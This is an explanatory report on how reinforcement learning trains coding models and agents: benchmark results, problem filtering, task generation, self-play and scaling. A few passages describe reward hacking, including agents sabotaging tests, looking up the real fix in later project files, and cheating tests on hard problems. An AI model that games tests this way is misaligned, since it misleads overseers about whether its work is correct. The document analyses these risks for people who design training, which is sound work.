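DeepSeek's account is more useful here because it gives scores after each stage of training. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. It solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and RL to make R1. The last column gives the share of tasks each model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects.

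| Model | How DeepSeek made it | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the pretrained model | 1444 | 43.2% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the pretrained model on thousands of examples of reasoning | 1534 | 39.6% |
| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 1687 | 44.6% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 1746 | 45.6% |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 2029 | 49.2% |

The first RL stage in R1's training added 153 points to the model's Codeforces rating and 5.0 percentage points to its SWE-bench score, and the second added 283 points and 3.6 percentage points. These gains probably understate RL's contribution, because about 600,000 of the examples used to train Dev3 were answers from a model that had completed the first RL stage.

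DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model made from the same pretrained model, had a rating of 1134 and solved 42.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. R1's rating was almost 900 points higher, but its score on these real software tasks was only about 7 percentage points higher. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the smaller gain to the time it takes to evaluate software engineering tasks, which had kept DeepSeek from using large-scale RL on them.

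OpenAI's models improved more on the same benchmark. o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points above GPT-4o, o1 a further 8.6 and o3 a further 22.8. OpenAI takes this as evidence that better reasoning helps beyond contests. That may be right, but the scores alone can't rule out that o3 improved because OpenAI trained it on software engineering tasks.

### Real software without running it

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided slow evaluation by not running the code. They collected 11 million pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and selected high-quality ones that fixed a reported bug. The model saw the bug report and the relevant files and wrote a fix. Its reward was the textual similarity between its fix and the one that people had accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.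 They trained Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (weights), with GRPO for 1,600 steps.

The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it made 500 attempts at each task and a separate procedure chose which one to submit. In a simpler test, Wei and colleagues told the model which files to change and let it write a single fix. The original Llama scored 5.4%, a fine-tuned version 29.6% and the RL version 34.8%. The RL version's gain of about 5 points over the fine-tuned version is a better measure of what RL added than its gain over the original, because only 12.2% of the original's answers were in the right format.

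RL on bug fixes also improved the model at other tasks. On a test of finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, its score rose from 60.5% to 71.6%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned version. On a mathematics test, its score rose from 70.9% to 73.7% under lenient marking, while fine-tuning made almost no difference.

But similarity is a poor substitute for correctness, because a working fix scores badly if it looks unlike the human one, and a near copy scores well even if it contains a fatal mistake. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the model from exploring other solutions, and they planned to let later models run code. They had also tried a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the human fix and 0 otherwise. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because there are so many ways to write the same fix.

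### Training an agent on a repository

As *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes, each training task for an agent includes a bug report, a snapshot of the repository (the project's files), the software needed to run it and a set of tests. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When it finishes, the training software runs the tests and gives a single reward for the whole attempt.

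The GRPO calculation can stay the same, but each reward contains less information about what the agent did right. Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, spending the first 40 on the wrong file before finding and fixing the bug. If two of the eight agents working on this task succeed, every token in this agent's episode gets +1.73, including those that led it to the wrong file. With enough episodes, the useful commands will stand out because they appear more often in successes than in failures, but a developer may not be able to run that many.

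One remedy is to reward individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried this in mathematics, using a second model to score each step of the reasoning. In a repository, no test can measure whether opening a particular file was useful, so a model would again have to judge each step, and its judgement is easier to exploit than a test. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that DeepSWE, an open-source agent, was rewarded using only the final test result. It also reports that the developers of another agent, Qwen3-Coder, ran 20,000 environments in parallel.

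*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, explains why computing rewards takes so long. For each reward, the software has to start a sandbox, wait while the agent makes tens to hundreds of tool calls, and then run the tests. Some episodes also fail because the sandbox does not start or the connection drops. If the software counts these as ordinary failures, it penalises the agent for problems the agent did not cause.

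The sandbox also has to be secure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes RL on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model. It recommends cutting off internet access and filtering the agent's commands, partly so that the agent cannot succeed by sabotaging the tests.

### What RL added in 2026

The *Rufus-Air* recipe also reports the effect of one stage of agent training. The model had already been through RL on reasoning and coding problems, and some general training as an agent. Training on about 4,000 coding-agent tasks then raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, from 38.8% to 40.2%. The SWE-bench gain is 11 tasks out of 500, so chance could account for much of it. The finished model scored 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified again, although its Terminal-Bench score rose further to 42.7%.

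This result suggests that a few thousand repository tasks are not enough to improve a good model much. It doesn't mean that RL contributes little to coding agents, because the measurement covers only one late stage with a small number of tasks, and a model that has already had a lot of RL has less to gain from more.

Nvidia's much smaller Nano-CC gained far more from fine-tuning and RL, but its gains were on contest problems, which are much easier to check. DeepSeek's results from a year earlier showed a similar contrast.

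Companies that sell coding agents can afford more training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built Composer 2 by taking a strong general-purpose model, continuing its pretraining and then using RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the main lesson was to train at a large scale on tasks that closely match what users do. It also says future versions will need better training methods for tasks that would take a person hours, including better ways to learn from rewards that arrive late.

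Scores on repository tasks have risen since R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified. In November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight successor to the models behind R1, at 80.6%. RL is only one possible reason, since these models also had newer pretraining. Their scores were lower on NL2Repo, where an agent must build an entire repository from a written description. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 56.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 38.5.

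## How does the training loop choose and create its own problems?

In RL, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems stop being useful. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty, and they can automate much of the search. Software can measure how often the model solves each problem and skip those it always or never solves. It can also have a model write new problems.

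### Active learning

Active learning began as a way to save on labelling. Suppose a developer has a million photographs and can pay people to label a thousand of them. The developer trains a rough classifier on the first few labels and runs it on the remaining photographs. People then label those the classifier is least sure about, the developer retrains it with the new labels, and the cycle repeats. Labelling a photograph that the classifier already gives a 99% chance of showing a cat will probably change the classifier little, whereas labelling one that it gives a 50% chance is informative whether or not the photograph shows a cat.

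In RL, the loop chooses problems for the model to attempt. A program scores the attempts, so the loop mainly requires computing power rather than human labour. The relevant uncertainty is whether the model will solve a problem, which depends on its pass rate *p*, the share of its attempts at that problem that pass.

A classifier can learn from an example that it always gets wrong, because the label contains the right answer. In RL, a failed attempt only shows that one answer was wrong.

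### Why the pass rate matters

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The average score is *p*. The average of the squared score is also *p*, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The variance is the second average minus the square of the first:

*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and it is largest, at 0.25, when *p* = 0.5.

GRPO, the method from the previous section that compares attempts within a group, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation. If a share *p* of *n* attempts pass, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and each pass has an advantage of (1 − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). There are *np* passes, so their advantages add up to *n*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With eight attempts, this total is 4 if four pass, 3.46 if two pass, 2.65 if one passes and 0 if none do. A problem with a pass rate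 some way from 50% can therefore be nearly as useful as one at 50%.

Even when the model sometimes solves a problem, all its attempts can get the same score by chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that eight attempts all get the same score is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. The table shows how that probability changes with more attempts.

| Pass rate | All 8 attempts score the same | All 16 | All 64 |
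|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost never |
| 20% | 17% | 2.8% | Almost never |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the model would need about 13 groups of eight attempts, on average, to get one group it could learn from.

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument for problems that the model solves about 50% of the time. They consider the distance between the current model and the best one that RL could produce, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting point. They derive a lower bound on this distance of *p*(1 − *p*)/2β², where *p* is the model's success rate. The bound is largest at *p* = 0.5.

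This formula is an approximation that works when β is large. At *p* = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With a much weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the exact distance is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. The mathematics is therefore a strong reason to avoid problems with pass rates of 0% or 100%, but only a weak reason to aim for exactly 50%.

### Skipping the problems that teach nothing

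*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, uses a method called dynamic sampling. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. The software throws out problems where all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, then draws more until the batch is full. Without this step, the useful part of each batch would shrink during training, because the share of problems that the model always solves keeps rising.

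The recipe's other changes raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 30% to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. But the researchers added it last, so we can't tell how much it would have helped without the others.

Bae and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varying which problems the software kept. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

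| Problems kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |

The strictest filter they tried on the 3B model, which kept problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6, beat the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half as many training steps. But the model has to attempt a problem before the software can discard it, and the step count doesn't include the time spent on discarded attempts. The strictest filter discarded so many that training could take longer overall. Somewhat looser filters saved both steps and time.

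Chance probably accounts for some of these differences. On AIME, one of the five benchmarks, a single question out of 30 changed the 3B model's score by 3.3 points. Dropping only the problems that the model never solved lowered its average to 24.9%, although it should have learned almost nothing from those problems.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave only bad ones. But DAPO's method discards whole problems, so the result may reflect this particular setup more than dynamic sampling itself.

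*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) accepts that dynamic sampling improves accuracy but argues that it uses hard problems inefficiently. On a hard problem, most groups of attempts contain only failures and have no effect on the model. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, so every remaining failure shares a group with a success and gets a negative advantage. The average failure then affects training much more than it would have without the discarding, while the average success has about the same effect. As a result, the model learns more about avoiding the wrong answers it has seen than about repeating the rare right one.

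The filter also throws away problems that the model could solve with more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder problems more attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 47%. *PVPO* (2025) has a larger model attempt any problem that the smaller one never solved, and adds its correct solution to the group. This works only if a stronger model exists, so it can't help a company whose model is the best.

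All the experiments whose scores appear above used mathematics. For programming, the best evidence that developers find filtering worthwhile is that they use it in expensive training runs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL on a mixture of coding, visual, cybersecurity and general tasks, with 1,568 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. An attempt averages more than 100,000 tokens. Xiaomi still discards all 16 attempts at a problem when they all pass or all fail, which wastes about two million tokens each time.

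During RL, the larger model's score on the DeepSWE coding benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6, at a cost of $2.6 million. Xiaomi didn't report a run without the filter, so the gain doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Xiaomi also grades in more detail, comparing attempts that passed the same tests and giving the better ones more credit.

### Curricula

A curriculum is a plan for which problems a model sees and when. In the simplest kind, researchers measure the difficulty of every problem before training and then fix the selection or the order. Bae and colleagues tried four versions of this on their 3B model, which scored between 26.3% and 28.4%. When they instead measured pass rates during training and kept the problems with rates between 0.2 and 0.8, the model scored 29.8%.

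A fixed plan goes out of date because the model changes. Bae and colleagues tested this by giving the same batches of problems to versions of the model from before, during and after training. The model in training solved about half of the problems throughout. The untrained and fully trained versions both solved a smaller share of the later batches, so the software had been choosing harder problems as training went on, without anyone ranking them in advance.

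An adaptive curriculum can also change the problems themselves. *SETA* (2026) builds command-line tasks and adapts them to the model's performance. *From Repositories to Training Environments* does something similar for tasks in which an agent must build a whole repository, but it judges new tasks by whether they are valid and by measurements of the code that take little compute. Estimating a pass rate would presumably take too much compute, because an agent would have to build the entire repository many times.

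### Building tasks from real repositories

Choosing problems well doesn't help once the model has solved everything in the collection. Contest problems are fairly easy to add, but repository tasks take much more work to prepare. Three research groups automated progressively more of this work.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) made programming tasks from bug reports and fixes on GitHub. They found 64,689 candidate tasks but could not run the code for most of them. After about 200 hours of human work on 11 projects, they had 2,438 usable tasks.

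*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built its problems from commits, the changes that programmers save to a project. Most commits have no bug report, so a language model wrote one after seeing the change and the tests that failed without it. Where there were no suitable tests, a model wrote those too.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the process by first getting a project running and then breaking it. They had a language model rewrite functions, used a script to make changes such as deleting a condition, combined several bugs, and undid old fixes. Software ran the project's tests and kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail. About half of the candidates qualified. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

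The table compares the three. Each group trained a version of the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The last column gives each version's score on SWE-bench Verified before and after training.

| Collection | Tasks | Who writes the task | What checks the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | People, in bug reports | Tests written by people | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | A model, from a real code change | Tests written by people or a model | 7.0% → 34.4% |
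| SWE-smith | 50,137 | A model or script plants the bug; a model writes the report | The project's existing tests | 6.8% → 40.2% |

In each case, the gains came from fine-tuning Qwen to imitate stronger models, such as Claude, rather than from RL. The stronger models attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained Qwen on the attempts that passed the tests. The results show that the tasks are good for collecting examples, but not how much a model could improve by practising on them alone.

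They also don't mean that planted bugs are twice as good as real ones, because Pan and colleagues trained on 491 successful attempts, whereas Yang and colleagues trained on 5,016 from a newer version of Claude. When Yang and colleagues used only 500, their model scored 28.2%, less than a point ahead of the R2E-Gym model trained on a similar number. Artificial bug reports also seem to work well. A model that Jain and colleagues trained on tasks with real reports scored 28.0%, and one they trained on tasks with model-written reports scored 27.8%.

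The type of bug matters more. Yang and colleagues compared types by training a smaller model on each and testing it on SWE-bench Verified. The model did worst, solving 5.7% of the problems, when its training bugs came from directly asking a language model to introduce them. It solved 8.8% when the language model had instead rewritten functions from descriptions, often creating bugs by accident, and 9.2% when the bugs came from undoing real fixes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses 13,407 real fixes to train a model that plants more realistic bugs.

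Task collections have since become much larger. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) gathered 100,000 tasks from 5,200 real repositories. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable tasks. That is roughly 200 times as many as the Rufus-Air recipe used in the late training stage that barely changed its scores.

### A model that sets its own problems

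The collections above are fixed before training begins, so they don't change as the model improves. In self-play, the model being trained also writes the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with short Python programs. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of example inputs and outputs.

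Python also checks the answers, so the model can't train on a mistaken answer key. To be valid, a program must run without errors, avoid certain dangerous packages and give the same output when run twice. The model earns a reward for its problem as well as for its solutions. The reward for a problem is 0 if the model solves it every time or never. Otherwise it is 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it is highest for problems the model solves only occasionally.

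Zhao and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The training used no problems written by people, though the model had already learned from a lot of human-written code in pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues also report that larger models gain more, but this is true of the combined score only because larger models gained more in mathematics. Coding gains were 3.7 points for a 3B model, 5.0 for the 7B model and 3.6 for a 14B model, so these results don't show that self-play on small programs teaches bigger models more programming.

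Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied self-play to whole repositories. (The lead researcher also led the earlier SWE-RL project.) The loop works like this:

1. The model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and breaks the code, for instance by deleting a large part of it or reversing an old change.
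2. It removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
3. Software checks that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every file the model changed contributes to the failure.
4. The same model, in a separate role, gets the broken code and the tests that are missing from it. It typically makes eight attempts at a repair.
5. Software restores the original tests and runs them. A repair scores +1 if they all pass and −1 if any fail.

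If a repair fails, the loop can turn the resulting code into a new bug. The software also deletes the project's change history so the model can't look up the original code.

An invalid bug earns −1, and a valid one that the model always or never fixes earns −0.8. Any other bug earns 1 − 1.8 times the share of repairs that succeed. With eight attempts, a bug with a true pass rate of *p* earns on average

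1 − 1.8[*p* + (1 − *p*)⁸]

The last term is the chance that all eight repairs fail. This average is highest when *p* is about a quarter. A harder bug would be worth more if the model fixed it, but the risk of eight failures would be too high.

Self-play training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. The model stayed ahead of one trained on the same repositories with bug reports and tests from people. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, although the self-play training included no such descriptions.

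This is good evidence that a model can learn from bugs it plants, but not that it learned because their difficulty was right. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug the same, however often the model fixed it, the results were almost as good. They suspect that one noisy number gives the model too little information about how to make a better bug.

A model that kept planting new bugs throughout training did better than one that trained only on repairing bugs from earlier self-play. How much the model learned also depended on people's instructions. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial ones, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and learned less than when Wei and colleagues told it to delete substantial pieces of code.

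### What counts as active learning

People sometimes call any loop that feeds a model's output back into training "active learning", which makes it hard to tell whether anything in the loop chooses what the model learns next. *From Repositories to Training Environments* distinguishes self-training, in which a model learns from its own successful solutions, from self-play, in which it also generates new problems.

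Plain self-training uses whatever problems the model happens to solve, which tend to be easy ones, so it isn't active learning. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their model's own successful attempts to the 491 from stronger models, its score on an easier version of SWE-bench fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In another experiment, keeping at most two successful attempts per task worked slightly better than keeping them all.

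Dynamic sampling is closer to active learning, though it chooses problems only after the model has attempted them. Absolute Zero fits the term better, since it rewards the model for writing problems that it can sometimes solve. Self-play SWE-RL has a similar reward, but removing that reward made little difference, so most of the method's success seems to come from having plenty of varied, checkable bugs.

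### What the leading companies do

The leading American AI companies have published little about how they create and select training problems. Some of the best public information comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. Companies buy environments from specialised startups and older data suppliers, and also build their own. Some work with software firms that know their own products well, and companies such as Cursor can turn data from their users into training tasks.

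Interviewees usually put the price of these tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. By comparison, SWE-smith's tasks cost about three cents each. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Part of a task's price covers the work of checking it. Interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task, and preventing it may take many revisions. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the real fix in a later version of the project's files.

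The interviews also show that companies pay attention to pass rates. Several people wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, while 128 attempts have a 92% chance. A company that can run many attempts per task can therefore train on much harder problems. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

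A pass rate of zero is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible. One supplier would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, so a cheap task that teaches the model nothing can waste several times its price.

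## Can these loops carry a model past the best human programmers?

These loops can probably carry a model past the best human programmers on work that a computer can check exactly. An AI has already outscored the best human in programming contests. The rest of an engineer's job is harder to train for, because no test can measure whether a design is sensible or whether the software does what the customer had in mind.

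### The argument from board games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 from the rules alone. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such successes inspired a widespread belief that reinforcement learning will let language models keep improving themselves too.

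A model that only imitates people is unlikely to become better than they are, but the argument goes that practice against a checker removes this limit, because the checker gives full marks to any program that works, even one that no human could have written. If the checker is reliable, the problems keep getting harder and the developer can afford to continue, then on this argument nothing in the method stops the model at the human level.

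Board games meet these conditions unusually well. The rules determine who won, and winning is a player's only goal. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so it gets harder to beat as the learner improves. In Go, even two players moving at random produce a winner, so the learner can learn from its first games.

These loops are harder to apply to programming. A program made of random characters practically never passes a test, so RL has to start from a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. Harder problems also don't appear automatically as the model improves. The model can make its own by planting bugs in working software, but becoming excellent at fixing those bugs doesn't necessarily teach it to design software.

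A computer can score some programming tasks without anyone knowing the answer in advance. It can time a program, so a model can keep making the program faster after beating the fastest human version. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, and a script can compare a replacement program's outputs with the original's. The argument from board games applies to these tasks with little adjustment, and fairly well to contest problems, although someone has to write the problems and their tests.

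### Does RL create ability or make it more reliable?

AlphaZero discovered new strategies during training. Yue and colleagues tested whether RL also gives language models abilities they did not start with. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the model's average pass rate, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems it can solve at all.

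Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves one in 20% of its attempts and the other in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 80% of its attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 40%, but pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 percentage points higher before RL than after it. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell.

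The programming results matter most here, partly because a model can hardly pass every test by guessing, whereas it can guess the answer to a mathematics problem. One of the two coding models had trained on 12,000 contest-style problems, and the other was DeepCoder, which has 14 billion parameters. The starting models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems even at large *k*.

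This may not be a general limit on RL. The runs were small compared with those of leading companies. DeepCoder's starting model had also learned from answers written by DeepSeek's R1, so it had some of the benefits of RL before its own RL training began. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model past the limits of its starting model.

ProRL (2025) tested longer training, using 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as new solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a small model has more left to learn than a large one.

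*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides measured real effects. It compared two models before and after RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had found, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on a puzzle that one of the original models rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to this model's training reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contest problems.

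Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort the solutions by method. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that RL introduced the method here, since a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

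Their explanation is that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mainly changes which strategies it picks. If RL raises the frequency of a rare strategy from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of seeing it within 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to almost 100%. The problem then looks newly solvable, although the model already had the strategy. If RL makes a rare strategy even rarer, the model stops solving problems that depend on it.

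During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model can gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gain. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. A developer might therefore avoid much of the loss by spending less effort on problems that the model already solves.

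Studies of models' internals have not settled whether RL adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal patterns of activity linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL but present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. These results concern narrow parts of a model's reasoning, and both could be right. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but describes a rough consensus that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

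On long tasks, greater reliability at each step can amount to a new ability, so the distinction between the two matters less for forecasting. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. To a developer, the task would seem to go from impossible to feasible, even though the model could already do every step. Greater reliability doesn't help if one of the steps needs an idea that the model never has.

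The limit that Yue and colleagues describe is set by what the pretrained model can do in hundreds of attempts, not by human ability. The model's best attempts may be better than any person's work, and the limit rises with each new pretrained model. OpenAI's o1-ioi, for example, could already write gold-medal programs for IOI 2024 but couldn't reliably pick them out, so it could have improved a lot through reliability alone.

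### What more computing power buys

An attempt graded only as a pass or a fail gives the training software at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss, however long the attempt took. If the model passes only 1% of the time, each attempt gives about 0.08 bits on average. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token.

Coding agents can process a lot of text for very little feedback. Each step of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 training used roughly 2.5 billion tokens on about 25,000 attempts. If the only feedback were pass or fail, each step would yield at most 25,000 bits, about three kilobytes. AlphaZero got much more feedback from each game. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves, so training had a target for every move as well as the result of the game.

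Bits are an imperfect measure of what a model learns, because a single bit can show that a whole approach works. But the cost per bit rises with task length. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens to finish a project, the developer pays about ten times as much to find out whether it succeeded.

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's pass rate *R* on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power *C* increases:

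*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, *B* was about 2. Doubling the computing from *C*mid brings the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, a second doubling brings it to 94%, and a third adds only about 4 points. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

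Changes to the training recipe or the model can raise the ceiling. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on mathematics problems. While that recipe was being developed, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute.

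The models practiced repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and a smaller run that added code showed the same kind of curve. Any pass rate has to level off eventually because it can't exceed 100%. The study is therefore good evidence that a given model gains less and less from a given set of problems. It doesn't test a loop that keeps adding harder problems, which the argument from board games depends on.

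Researchers also can't always tell when the flattening will begin. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to their first 200 training steps, one with a ceiling and one in which every doubling of computing adds the same improvement, and the two were nearly identical over those steps. When they continued training to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Their predictions were also less reliable for coding than for mathematics.

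Some forecasters expect a slowdown for a simpler reason. RL used to need little computing compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining. Starting from that level, a company can do ten times as much RL and increase its total training computing by only about a third. The next tenfold increase would more than triple the total. OpenAI had already increased its RL computing more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

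Time horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the faster growth to RL and predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing. Some readers thought they could already see the slowdown in the horizons at 80% reliability.

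Results from the first half of 2026 don't support the predicted slowdown in RL, since Anthropic's Mythos preview roughly doubled the longest 80% horizon in May. But that is only one model, and the forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true. Faster pretraining could also hide a slowdown in RL. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected companies to use far more computing for training in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and progress to be faster than in 2025.

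### When passing the tests isn't enough

If a clear program and a tangled one pass the same tests, a reward based on those tests gives them the same score, so training doesn't favor the clear one, even if nobody will be able to change the other next year. The problems with a bad design often appear months later, when someone needs a new feature, long after the training episode has ended. Tests also can't show that the customer wanted something else. A developer can use another model to grade readability and design, but the model in training may learn to score well without writing better code. DeepSeek found a similar problem with its reward for helpfulness.

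Models can also cheat the tests, and this problem gets worse as the tasks get harder. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 10% of its attempts and passes by cheating in another 20%. Two-thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are then cheats. If a harder problem lowers the honest rate to 1% and the cheating rate stays the same, cheats make up 95%. A loop meant to surpass human ability will spend most of its time on problems like that, which the people checking its work may not be able to solve either.

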